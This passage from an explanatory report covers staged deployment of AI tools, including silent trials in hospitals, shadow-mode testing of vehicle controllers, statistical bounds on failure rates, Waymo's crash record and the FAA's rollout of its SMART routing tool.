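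In Boston, the live notes were written years after many of those in the agent's test set, used different templates and covered a wider range of cases. The live F1 score also covers how well the agent identified what had caused each side effect and how certain the doctor was, but the agent had scored at least 0.91 on each of these with stored notes. Its severity grades matched the human reviewer's in 62% of the live notes. Two people labelled the first 102 notes and one person labelled the rest, so some of the disagreement may come from human error. Gallifant and colleagues did not calculate in advance how many notes they needed.

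The agent stayed unchanged for the next phase, which made the phases easier to compare. In this phase, 17 research staff reviewed notes with and without the agent's help. The agent cut the median time per note from 428 to 242 seconds and made the staff somewhat more accurate. However, the notes came from the older collection, so the study does not show how staff cope with the agent's weaker performance on live notes. The changes to the staff's screen came from a separate field study, not the silent trial.

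The model's accuracy fell from 0.88 in the earlier test to 0.78 in live use, although Rigny and colleagues describe the results as consistent. It made about 236 wrong predictions in 1,052 live admissions, compared with the 126 or so that the hospital would have expected from the test. Their published figures imply that around 63% of the live admissions were long stays, compared with 73% in the test set. That difference explains only about one percentage point of the fall, so the model had become worse at recognising both short and long stays.

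A criterion written beforehand would have settled whether 0.78 was good enough. The same problem arose in the team's next step, a 25-patient pilot in which a different model showed doctors similar past cases. The doctors rated its usefulness 4.2 out of 10 on average. Rigny and colleagues consider this a good sign, arguing that a very high score would mean the model told doctors what they already knew. That may be true, but readers can't tell what score would have counted as a failure.

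Live performance can fall much further than it did in Zurich, Boston and London. Rigny and colleagues cite an earlier silent trial in which the AUC of a model for kidney obstruction in infants dropped from 0.90 to 0.50, no better than chance. The Zurich, Boston and London teams all drew lessons about monitoring or further testing, but a silent trial protects patients only if a poor result can change the deployment plan.

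### What most silent trials leave out

These weaknesses are common. In *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (*Nature Health*, 2026), Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues found 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025 among 891 articles. The trials differed widely in terminology, purpose and reporting. Nearly all gave technical measures such as the AUC. Far fewer checked the outputs against what was true of the patients in the clinic, and those that did varied in thoroughness. The review also found relatively little about how people would use the tools or whether anyone had consulted those affected.

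There are no formal guidelines for silent trials, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Melissa McCradden, one of the reviewers, wants the trials to become mandatory, and her international project is developing guidance. That guidance should probably come before any mandate, because a team could satisfy a rule that required only "a silent trial" by reporting an AUC without checking the outcomes.

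Many hospitals would also need better facilities. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* reports on interviews with 27 US health-care leaders in May and June 2026. Of the organisations that had deployed AI tools from outside suppliers, 92% had evaluated them in some way, but only 44% of the leaders had a dedicated testing environment.

### Shadow mode for machines that act

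Developers of cars and industrial controllers can do something similar, usually called "shadow mode". The new controller receives the same sensor data as the old one and computes commands, but these go only into a log. The old controller, or a human driver, keeps control of the machine. Engineers then study the moments when the logged commands differed from what the old controller or driver did.

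An average over all these data can hide a dangerous weakness. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a method that counts successes and failures separately for each situation, such as a combination of weather and time of day. They tried it on software that detects people in photographs of roads:

| Situation | People detected | People missed | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
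| All photographs | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

The method adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count. With r successes and s failures, the estimated rate is (r + 1) / (r + s + 2), which for fog at dawn or dusk is 6/24, or 25%. The estimate's uncertainty is 2 / (r + s + 2), about 8% here and less than 0.01% for all photographs together. The imaginary cases matter most when there are few real ones. The software missed the only truck in the photographs of foggy nights, so the method estimates a detection rate of 33% with an uncertainty of 67%, whereas a simple count would give zero. If the system gives rain a probability of 80%, it adds 0.8 of each result to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

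The method calculates an overall detection rate by weighting the rate in each situation by how often that situation occurs. This helps when a company moves its cars to a new city. Suppose 20% of the people the cars meet there are in fog at dawn or dusk, where the software missed 17 of 22 people. If it detects 65% of the others, the overall rate falls to 57%. Herd and colleagues suggest keeping the system out of such fog or collecting more data on those conditions first. Keeping it out seems the better choice for now. The sample is small, and some of the 22 people may have been in the same photograph, but a detector with a true rate of 65% would very rarely miss 17 of 22.

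Herd and colleagues acknowledge most of the method's limits. Ten conditions with two values each already produce 1,024 situations, many of them with almost no data. Old results count as much as new ones even if the software's performance has drifted, and the method cannot allow for situations nobody has thought of. The test also used photographs in which people had already marked every pedestrian. A car in shadow mode has no such labels, so its developers need another way to find out what was there.

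Even a perfectly labelled log is limited because it records what the new controller would have done at each moment, but what happened next followed from the old controller's actions. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph) when a stationary lorry comes into view 60 metres ahead. The old controller brakes immediately at 5 metres per second squared, and the car stops after 40 metres. The new controller would have braked equally hard but a second and a half later, after the car had covered 30 metres. The car would then have needed 40 metres to stop with only 30 left, and would have hit the lorry at 10 metres per second (22 mph).

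The log contains no crash because the old controller has already slowed the car to 12.5 metres per second by the time the new one would brake. The lorry is then still 36 metres away, and the car needs only 16 metres to stop. An engineer who reads the log sees a disagreement that lasted a second and a half and caused no harm.

A silent run can hide small errors in the same way. If the new controller proposes steering slightly too far to the right, the old one still keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so each proposed command looks nearly correct. If the new controller were driving, the errors could add up until the car left the lane, a situation the controller might have had little training to handle.

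Engineers can reconstruct the lorry example with a calculation because the lorry does not move. A simulation can reconstruct more complicated scenes, but it needs assumptions about how other people would have reacted. A pedestrian who waited because the old controller kept going might have stepped out if the new one had slowed down.

A hospital would face this problem if its tool proposed changes to drug infusions. If the tool would have raised the dose and the doctor left the dose alone, nobody knows what the higher dose would have done. *AI as an intervention* recommends off-policy evaluation, a family of statistical methods that use records of past decisions to estimate what a different way of deciding would have achieved. These methods need records of similar patients whose doctors did raise the dose. If doctors raised it only for patients who were sicker in ways the records don't show,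 the estimate will be wrong.

To find out how a new controller handles the results of its own actions, developers eventually have to let it act. The Simplex pattern, with its monitor and simple backup controller, is a fairly safe way to begin.

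## How much trouble-free operation proves

Suppose the hospital lets its tool adjust drug infusions on one ward, within limits that a simple monitor enforces, and none of the first 300 patients receives a dangerous dose. How much this record should reassure the staff depends on how likely it would be if the tool were dangerous.

### The rule of three

Assume that every patient has the same probability p of getting a dangerous dose, and that one patient's outcome has no bearing on the next. The probability that n patients in a row avoid one is then (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

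(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n.

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on a tool's failure rate is about 3/n after n patients without a failure. After 300 patients without a dangerous dose, the bound is 1 in 100, which would be unacceptable for a drug infusion. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 patients without a dangerous dose. One failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and a second raises it to 6.3.

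Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that the 95% describes the test rather than the system. If the true failure rate were above the bound, a record this clean would occur at most 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the tool is safe enough. Calculating that probability requires a judgement, made before seeing the record, of how likely the tool was to be safe.

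### Miles without a death

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse, a company needs about

3 / (1.09 × 10<sup>−8</sup>) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take twelve and a half years. If one person died along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

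Cars safer than human drivers would often fail this test too. A car twice as safe as the average human driver has only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. A company could instead allow for deaths and compare its cars' death rate with that of human drivers. But if its cars' rate were 20% lower, it would need about 5 billion miles, with some 43 deaths, to show with 95% confidence that the difference wasn't just luck.

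Testing alone therefore can't show whether a car is safe enough to release. The cars would have to drive about as much as a commercial fleet does, among the people the test is supposed to protect, and the company would probably replace the software long before the test ended.

Aviation met the same obstacle decades ago. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites the requirement that a catastrophic failure in an airliner have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion flight hours without such a failure. For software, Western aviation regulators instead accept proof that the developers followed strict practices. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both good development and independent checks that include statistical testing. Such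 testing is feasible because a single protection system in a nuclear plant usually has a much less extreme target, with other layers of defence behind it.

### Starting from a belief

A company usually also has evidence from simulations, track tests and design reviews, and Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine it with a record of failure-free operation. The assessor, who judges whether the system is safe enough, first assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. These probabilities form the prior, which the assessor updates as results come in. But nobody can justify a separate probability for each of infinitely many rates, and when the record contains no failures, the result depends heavily on those unjustified details of the prior.

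In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence can support, such as "I am 90% sure that this car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate". Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leaves the assessor least confident after taking the operating record into account.

For a record without deaths, Zhao and colleagues prove what this worst prior looks like. It puts the 90% on the highest rate that the statement allows, ε = 1.09 × 10<sup>−10</sup> deaths per mile. It puts the other 10% just above the required limit, p = 1.09 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, because a car that narrowly misses the requirement is the unsafe car most likely to survive the test. After n miles without a death, the odds that the car meets the requirement are

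(0.9 / 0.1) × e<sup>(p − ε)n</sup>.

Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The clean miles therefore have to multiply the starting odds of 9 to 1 by 19/9, which gives

n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles.

That is a quarter of RAND's figure, but it is lower only because of the assessor's starting belief. An assessor who is only 10% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human needs 476 million miles, and one who is 95% sure needs none. Being 90% sure of this before any road test is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the confidence could come from a simple conventional safety system that backs up the learned software, since engineers know how to verify one.

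The method requires many more miles if people die. With 43 deaths, the assessor who started out 90% sure would need 79 billion miles to support the claim that RAND's method supports after 5 billion.

### Confidence in the next stage

Bishop and colleagues work out how likely the system is to get through the next stage without a failure. This is a more modest goal than showing that the failure rate is below some tiny number, and it suits staged deployment better. If the probability is high enough, the stage can go ahead, and if it passes without a failure, its record supports a larger stage. They call this bootstrapping confidence.

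In the simplest case, an assessor is 90% sure that a system has no dangerous fault and so will never fail. If it does have a fault, it fails with some unknown probability in each unit of use, which could be a trip, a mile or a patient. Let x be the probability that a faulty system would get through n units without failing. It would get through n + m units with probability x<sup>1 + m/n</sup>. Once the system has completed n units without a failure, the probability that it completes another m is therefore

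(0.9 + 0.1x<sup>1 + m/n</sup>) / (0.9 + 0.1x).

Nobody knows x, so the assessor uses the value between 0 and 1 that gives the smallest result. If x is close to 0, a faulty system would almost certainly have failed by now, so the clean record is good evidence that there is no fault. If x is close to 1, the fault causes failures so rarely that the next stage will probably go well anyway. The worst value is somewhere in between. When the next stage is as large as all the use so far (m = n), it is 0.49, which means the fault had about an even chance of staying hidden until now. The probability of a clean next stage is then 97.4%. Dividing the probability of a fault among several possible faults can't lower this figure.

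| Size of the next stage, compared with all use so far | Lowest probability of no failure, starting 90% sure | Starting 50% sure |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| The same | 97.4% | 82.8% |
| Twice | 96.0% | 75.0% |
| 5 times | 94.0% | 65.2% |
| 10 times | 92.7% | 59.6% |
| 100 times | 90.5% | 51.6% |

As the next stage grows, the guarantee falls back towards the assessor's starting belief, because a short record is hardly any evidence about a very long future. If the hospital has used the tool on one ward for 100 days and now extends it to ten similar wards for another 100, the next stage is ten times as large as the record, and the guarantee is 92.7%. If it uses the tool on those ten wards for only ten days before reviewing the results again, the stage is the same size as the record, and the guarantee is 97.4%.

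Gradual growth limits the risk that people take on between one decision and the next, and the number of wards using the tool when the first failure happens. It doesn't remove faults, so an assessor who starts out 90% sure that the system has no faults still accepts up to a 10% chance that it will eventually fail, however slowly the hospital proceeds.

### When the fleet grows

A growing fleet also uses up its safety margin sooner than a fleet of constant size, because it accumulates use faster. Bishop and colleagues consider an assessor who is 92% sure that a vehicle will never fail and who wants 95% confidence that the next period will be free of failures. That assessor can accept five times as much future use as past use.

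Suppose a company runs five vehicles in a confined site, such as a mine, for two years. That makes 120 vehicle-months without a mishap, enough to support another 600. With five vehicles, 600 vehicle-months would last ten years, but if the company starts adding ten vehicles a month, that margin shrinks to about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the margin above 15 months.

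If production is steady from the start, total use grows with the square of time, because both the number of vehicles and their time on the road increase. Total use therefore reaches six times its present level after √6, or about 2.45, times as long as it took to reach that level. After one clean year, the assessor has enough confidence for roughly another year and a half, rather than the five more years that constant use would allow. After five clean years, the assessor has enough confidence for another 7.2 years, or 5.8 if the company then doubles production.

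### Where the assumptions give way

The weakest assumption is that the system might never fail. Bishop and colleagues think this could be plausible for a simple safety monitor in a controlled environment, but not for the learned software that drives a car through a city. The hospital tool already misses one deteriorating patient in five, so the assumption is false for its warnings. It might hold for a narrower function, such as a monitor that never lets through a dose above the limit. Even carefully developed software can fail. Early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight, and the first control system of the Ariane 5 rocket was certain to destroy it.

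For more complex systems, Bishop and colleagues replace "never fails" with "fails so rarely that it makes no difference over the period in question". Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that a test car has at most one accident in 100 million kilometres, and wants 90% confidence that the tests will be accident-free. One car can drive for the first month, three cars for the second and nine for the third. After these 13 vehicle-months, the nine cars can continue for about four more months. If each car covers 10,000 km a month, the approximation holds for about 100 vehicle-months, which is enough for a test programme but far too little for a taxi service.

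The formula also no longer works after a failure, because a single failure rules out the possibility that the system is perfect and removes all the confidence based on it. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, when a serious accident would be alarming anyway. A large fleet will eventually have accidents even if it is acceptably safe, and assessing its safety then requires other methods.

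The assumption that failures are independent is doubtful too. Failures often come in clusters, because a storm or a corrupted memory can cause one error after another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) adds a second unknown to the calculation, the probability that one failure follows directly on another. If the assessor suspects clustering at all, a clean record at first raises the worst-case confidence, but a very long one eventually lowers it. A long run without failures might mean that the system is good, but it might also mean that the tests were too easy or that nobody was detecting the failures. Some isolated failures can even leave the assessor more confident than none, because they are evidence against clustering.

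If the system might be perfect, confidence levels off instead of declining. For an assessor who is 70% sure of perfection and gives clustering a 10% probability, confidence levels off at about 87.5%, and more testing of the same kind won't raise it. The assessor would need a different kind of evidence, such as a check that the tests can detect failures engineers have introduced on purpose.

Conditions also have to stay the same. A summer of clean driving is poor evidence about winter, and one test car can't sample every district where a fleet will later operate. Zhao and colleagues consider a company that has driven 69 million clean miles in one city and moves to another. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new city is no more dangerous for the car, the company needs about 19 million more miles there. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the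 first city took. The second city can require more miles because the assessor had a direct reason to think the car very safe in the first, but has only an uncertain comparison to rely on in the second. The same calculation applies to a new version of the software.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that can fail either by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Whether the log distinguishes the two makes no difference until a failure occurs, but it can then greatly change how much further failure-free operation is needed. In one example, an assessor who knows which kind of failure occurred needs about a thousand times as much to regain 95% confidence as one who knows only that there was a failure.

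The less informed assessor is being too optimistic. A good monitor might almost never make one of the two errors, so seeing that error is strong evidence that the monitor is bad. An assessor can't get this evidence from a log that records only "failure". The figures are extreme because the example involves nearly a trillion classifications and a worst-case prior. Even so, the hospital should record from the first day whether each failure was a missed patient, a false alarm or a wrong dose, which is easy to do.

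### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon expert on driverless car safety, rejects this approach for public roads. In his 2022 talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance*, he argued that using miles already driven to justify driving more exposes other road users to undue risk, as does relying on a system being "probably perfect". He said the same of phased releases of software updates.

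The rarity of fatal crashes gives his objection a good deal of force. A car ten times as deadly as the average human driver has a 34% chance of covering 10 million miles without killing anyone. A company that expanded on the strength of those miles would know little about how deadly its cars were, and it would learn the rest from crashes that harmed pedestrians and other drivers who had never agreed to take part.

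Koopman would bootstrap on the safety case instead of on vehicle testing. Bishop and colleagues describe his earlier work as combining accident data with leading indicators, such as near misses, that can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. The company updates its safety case as these data come in. When the empty Waymo car drove on into a flooded road in April 2026, the trip would have counted as trouble-free in a tally of injuries. But if a safety case claimed that "the car does not enter deep water", that one trip would refute the claim, and the company would have to find out why it happened before expanding.

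Bishop and colleagues concede part of this. They say their method creates no evidence "out of thin air", and the initial confidence has to come from verification and testing before the system goes into use. For cars on ordinary roads, they recommend it only for the early period, alongside continued simulation and analysis. They also point out that companies already expand based on clean records. With a calculation, companies can at least see how much risk each expansion involves, which they would probably underestimate by intuition.

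Both sides require a sound argument for safety before the first trip, but they disagree on whether anyone can turn that argument into a number like 90%. That may be possible for a simple monitor, but for a learned driving system the number would be mostly guesswork, and a precise-looking result would make it seem more reliable than it is. Koopman's approach is the better basis for deciding whether to expand. The formula can still rule out an expansion, because if even an optimistic starting belief can't justify the next stage, that stage is too big. The assessor can also count near misses or breaches of a safety limit as failures, as Bishop and colleagues allow, to detect problems before they cause injuries.

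### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo's cars have now driven enough miles to be compared directly with human drivers on several kinds of crash. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes on surface streets, whoever was at fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

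| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

(The counts follow from Waymo's published rates and are approximate. The intervals treat the human figures as exact.)

These differences are too large to be due to chance, but a biased comparison might explain some of them. Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't make this correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, which probably understates its cars' advantage. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a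 careful, sober driver would be harder to beat. Including them is still right if the question is what happens when Waymo's cars replace the current mix of drivers.

Results for single cities are much less certain. Waymo's cars had no crashes with serious injuries in Atlanta, which the company lists as a 100% reduction. But human drivers would be expected to have only about two such crashes over the same 8.6 million miles. By the rule of three, Waymo's true rate could be as high as 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22.

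The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison using about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Driverless car companies must report even tiny bumps, so the researchers had to judge which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes reported by driverless car operators met that standard, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*.

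IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure. The two analyses used different methods, so their agreement is the best reason to believe the result. The reduction in all police-reportable crashes varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

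Neither comparison covers all the driving that people do. TechSpot reports that the Waymo cars in the IIHS study drove mostly on slower streets rather than highways, and that a larger share of their crashes happened in the dark. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) note that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped. Waymo's cities have little snow. Waymo's own comparison leaves out freeways, where the company paused service in May 2026 because of problems around construction sites.

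Waymo also combines the records of many software versions, so the figures measure how its cars have done on average since the service began, not how safe the current version is. It says that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for a statistical comparison. It therefore uses its safety case to decide whether to release each version, and the crash record as a check afterwards. In that respect, Waymo's stated practice is closer to Koopman's proposal than to bootstrapping on miles.

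Waymo's 271 million miles don't show that its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers, although the total is close to RAND's 275 million. RAND's figure applies only if there are no deaths, and the news article *Data* describes one from September 2025. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road, and died after another car hit them and drove off. This death counts even if the Waymo car did nothing wrong, because human death rates also include crashes in which one of the drivers was blameless. Even if it had been the only death in all those miles, the 95% upper bound on Waymo's death rate would be about 1.75 per 100 million miles, well above the 1.09 that RAND used for human drivers.

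Waymo says it has too few miles to compare deaths separately, so it counts them with serious injuries. It also cites a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Together with the drop in serious injuries, this makes a lower death rate likely. But the inference assumes that deaths in driverless cars will have causes similar to those of current injuries. A rare fault that sent cars into deep water, for example, could cause several deaths without first causing many injuries.

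## Expanding use step by step: limits, gates and stop rules

Waymo's cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles, so the company can compare them with human drivers. A hospital that has just finished a silent trial has no such record, and it has to decide how much use to allow while it builds one. It should write those limits into a rollout plan before any nurse sees a warning, because people tend to judge a disappointing result more leniently once the hospital has bought the tool and trained its staff.

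### What grows at each stage

A tool's use can grow in four ways: it can run at more sites, for more hours, in more conditions or with more authority. In a hospital with four wards of about 25 patients each, a plan for the deterioration tool might look like this:

| Stage | What is new | Where the tool runs | Patients before a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nurses see the warnings | One surgical ward, weekdays, daytime | 500 |
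| 2 | Hours | The same ward, day and night | 500 |
| 3 | Sites | All four wards | 2,500 |
| 4 | Conditions | All four wards, now including patients on beta-blockers | 2,500 |
| 5 | Authority | One ward, where the tool calls the emergency team unless a nurse cancels | 500 |

Under the plan, the hospital changes one thing at a time so that staff can tell what caused a problem. Suppose it started using the tool at night and on three more wards in the same week, and nurses then took twice as long to respond to warnings. The cause could be too few staff at night or poor training on the new wards. Staff could compare nights with days on the original ward, but that ward gets only one or two warnings a day, so the comparison would take weeks.

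In stage 5, the hospital goes back to a single ward because giving the tool more authority makes each mistake worse. By then the hospital has plenty of evidence about the warnings, but none about how nurses behave when the tool acts unless they stop it.

This approach is slow, so the hospital can reasonably combine low-risk changes, such as adding two similar wards at once. The gate after stage 1 might require that nurses reached 90% of flagged patients within 15 minutes and that fewer than five deteriorating patients went without a warning. Each gate also needs a deadline. If the deciding committee hasn't met by then, the tool should stay at its current stage, but someone should be accountable for the delay.

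### The first site

The safest place to start is a ward where a missed warning would do the least harm, such as a unit next to intensive care with a nurse for every two patients. A good result there would also be the weakest evidence that the tool helps, because those nurses would notice most deteriorating patients without it. Starting on a thinly staffed ward with many elderly patients would give better evidence about the rest of the hospital, but it would put patients at more risk.

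A hospital can avoid some of this conflict by choosing an ordinary ward and making it temporarily safer. It could add an experienced nurse to each shift to examine every patient, regardless of the tool's output. The patients, monitors and data feed would still be typical. The extra nurse changes how the ward works, so removing that nurse should count as a separate stage.

### Limits, and the power to stop

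A cap on exposure limits the harm from faults that nobody has noticed yet. The cap works better when it counts patients rather than weeks, because a busy month exposes more people than a quiet one. Software can enforce it by switching the warnings off after the 500th patient unless someone renews permission. Nurses would need advance notice, because losing the warnings in the middle of a night shift is also a hazard.

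The plan should name who can stop the tool at any hour, including overnight. Stopping should be easier than restarting. For example, the nurse in charge of a ward could switch off the warnings there without asking anyone, but switching them back on would require a review by someone whose job doesn't depend on the launch. This will lead to some needless stops, but each would leave the ward without the tool for only a few hours, and the ward managed without it last year.

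Staff also need to rehearse the rollback, meaning a return to an earlier version, a smaller operating domain or work without the tool. CrowdStrike's engineers withdrew their faulty update quickly, but the crashed computers could not receive the correction. On an ordinary afternoon, the hospital could switch the tool off and time how long it takes for every screen to show "tool off" and for nurses to start using the points score. The rehearsal is worth repeating at each stage, because nurses who have relied on warnings for a year may have forgotten how to add up the points.

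### A stop rule for the hospital tool

A stop rule specifies in advance which results will halt a stage. Some should halt it immediately, such as one patient receiving another patient's warnings. Missed cases are harder to judge, because even a tool that works as promised will miss one deteriorating patient in five.

In 500 patients, the hospital expects ten deteriorations. At 80% sensitivity the tool should miss two of them. The hospital decides to stop if it misses five or more. If each miss is independent of the others, the probability of exactly k misses among ten deteriorating patients is

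(10 choose k) × 0.2<sup>k</sup> × 0.8<sup>10 − k</sup>.

This gives 2.6% for five misses and about 0.6% for six or more, so a tool that still has 80% sensitivity triggers the rule about 3% of the time. If sensitivity has fallen to 50%, 0.2 and 0.8 both become 0.5, and the tool triggers the rule 62% of the time, so it has a 38% chance of passing the stage.

A stricter limit would catch more bad tools and also stop more good ones:

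| The hospital stops at | Sensitivity still 80% | Fallen to 65% | Fallen to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more misses | 32% | 74% | 95% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 49% | 83% |
| 5 or more | 3% | 25% | 62% |
| 6 or more | 0.6% | 9% | 38% |

No row is good in every column, because ten deteriorations provide too little information. With 2,500 patients and 50 deteriorations, the hospital could stop at 16 misses. A tool that catches 80% of deteriorations would again trigger the rule about 3% of the time, but one that catches 65% would trigger it 72% of the time, and one that catches 50% would do so 99.7% of the time.

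Small stages therefore protect patients mainly by keeping exposure low, and passing one is weak evidence that the tool works. Suppose the hospital initially saw a 10% chance that sensitivity had dropped to 50%. After a stage with fewer than five misses, that chance is still about 4%. The hospital should keep a running count of misses across stages so that the evidence accumulates as exposure grows.

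A small stage can still answer questions about frequent events. The same 500 patients should produce about 32 warnings, enough to show whether nurses are ignoring most of them.

The rule also needs careful wording. The number of deteriorations in 500 patients varies, and an unlucky month might have 15. If the hospital counts misses without adjusting for this variation, a good tool triggers the rule about 5% of the time, and one with 50% sensitivity triggers it only about 56% of the time. Ending the stage at the tenth deterioration instead of the 500th patient avoids the problem, as long as an overall cap stays in place. Staff must also count patients whom early treatment saved from collapse. If they leave out four of the eight patients the tool caught, its sensitivity will appear to be 67%.

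### The FAA's routing tool

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the country's air traffic control, began limited use of an AI tool called SMART around Washington, D.C., on 21 September 2026. SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion and suggest better routes and departure times. Air Space Intelligence developed it under a 12-year contract worth $875 million.

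SMART is an advisory tool. According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists in Washington analyse its data and send suggestions to a national command centre in Virginia. The command centre passes them to local facilities, whose managers decide whether to use them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

SMART at first covered the airspace around Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports. The FAA planned to expand it gradually, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*, and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had said in August that the staged rollout would be complete in spring 2027. On 10 November the FAA extended SMART to all 22 of its en route centres, which manage high-altitude traffic across the country. Twenty-four House Democrats wrote in a letter on 24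 November that the expansion came 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period. By that count, the period would have ended on 20 December.

The FAA reported that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights by then, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is fewer than four flights a day, and a total saving of 30 hours and about 14,000 gallons. Controllers handle up to 45,000 flights a day nationwide, according to GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026), although only a small share of those are in the Washington region.

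The savings are plausible but hard to interpret. Infobae's *Estados Unidos usará IA en todo su espacio aéreo para reordenar vuelos* (2026) notes that the FAA did not explain how it calculated them, and cites the magazine Airways on other missing information, including how often local facilities accepted the suggestions. SMART is a much better tool if managers accepted 180 of 200 suggestions than if they accepted 180 of 2,000. The average also leaves out any delays that rerouted aircraft caused to other flights.

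MeriTalk reported that FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford defended the expansion at a House hearing on 1 December. He said that people in aviation had asked to test SMART on routes outside the capital region, and that the FAA was validating it with airlines to help them plan better routes. He also described a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather information had indicated and forced 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert. He said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find a way around the storm.

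Industry demand is a reason to want the next stage, but it doesn't show that the tool has performed well enough to justify it. The storm example shows only what SMART might have done. A better argument, which Bedford does not seem to have made, is that a routing tool may need wide coverage to work well. A flight from Denver to Washington crosses the airspace of several centres, so a trial at one end can test only part of the route.

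Bedford's strongest point was that SMART runs separately from the systems in towers and en route centres. A bad suggestion from SMART can cause delays, waste fuel or send too much traffic into one area, but SMART cannot give an aircraft an instruction. On 13 November, three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure led to a nationwide ground stop, an order that keeps flights from taking off, and people asked whether SMART was involved. Officials found no link, on the grounds that the tool does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*).

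Critics mainly asked about benchmarks and training. On 9 October more than two dozen lawmakers had asked the FAA to pause the tool. FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* reports that they had heard from several sources that frontline staff learned of it a few days in advance or not at all. The controllers' union, which has more than 15,000 members, said it had no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART. Davis's *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* reports that, according to officials, phased testing, employee training and assessments came before the national expansion. Both accounts could be true if the training reached the specialists who review the suggestions but not the controllers who work with the results.

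Some of the criticism is weaker. In October, House Democrats asked Congress's auditors to investigate, worried among other things that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information", according to MeriTalk. Hallucination is typical of language models, but SMART uses predictive machine learning, which can be wrong in other ways. They also questioned why the FAA had started in congested airspace. But a tool for preventing congestion would have little to do in a quiet region, and local managers could reject its suggestions. Washington was a defensible first site if the staff there understood what the tool was showing them.

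At the hearing, Representative Hank Johnson asked which benchmarks would show that SMART was ready to expand. Bedford replied that the project included a safety officer and described how the tool was separated from controllers' systems, but he named no specific benchmarks. Those measures concern how much damage the tool could do, but without the benchmarks, nobody outside the FAA can judge whether the first stage has gone well.

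SMART's limited authority justifies rolling it out faster than a tool that separates aircraft. But the FAA expanded it everywhere at once, so it now has no centres without SMART to compare with those that use it. If it had waited for the 90 days to end and then added five centres a month in random order, it could have measured SMART's effect on delays and still finished in April 2027, within Duffy's original schedule.

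### Waymo's freeways

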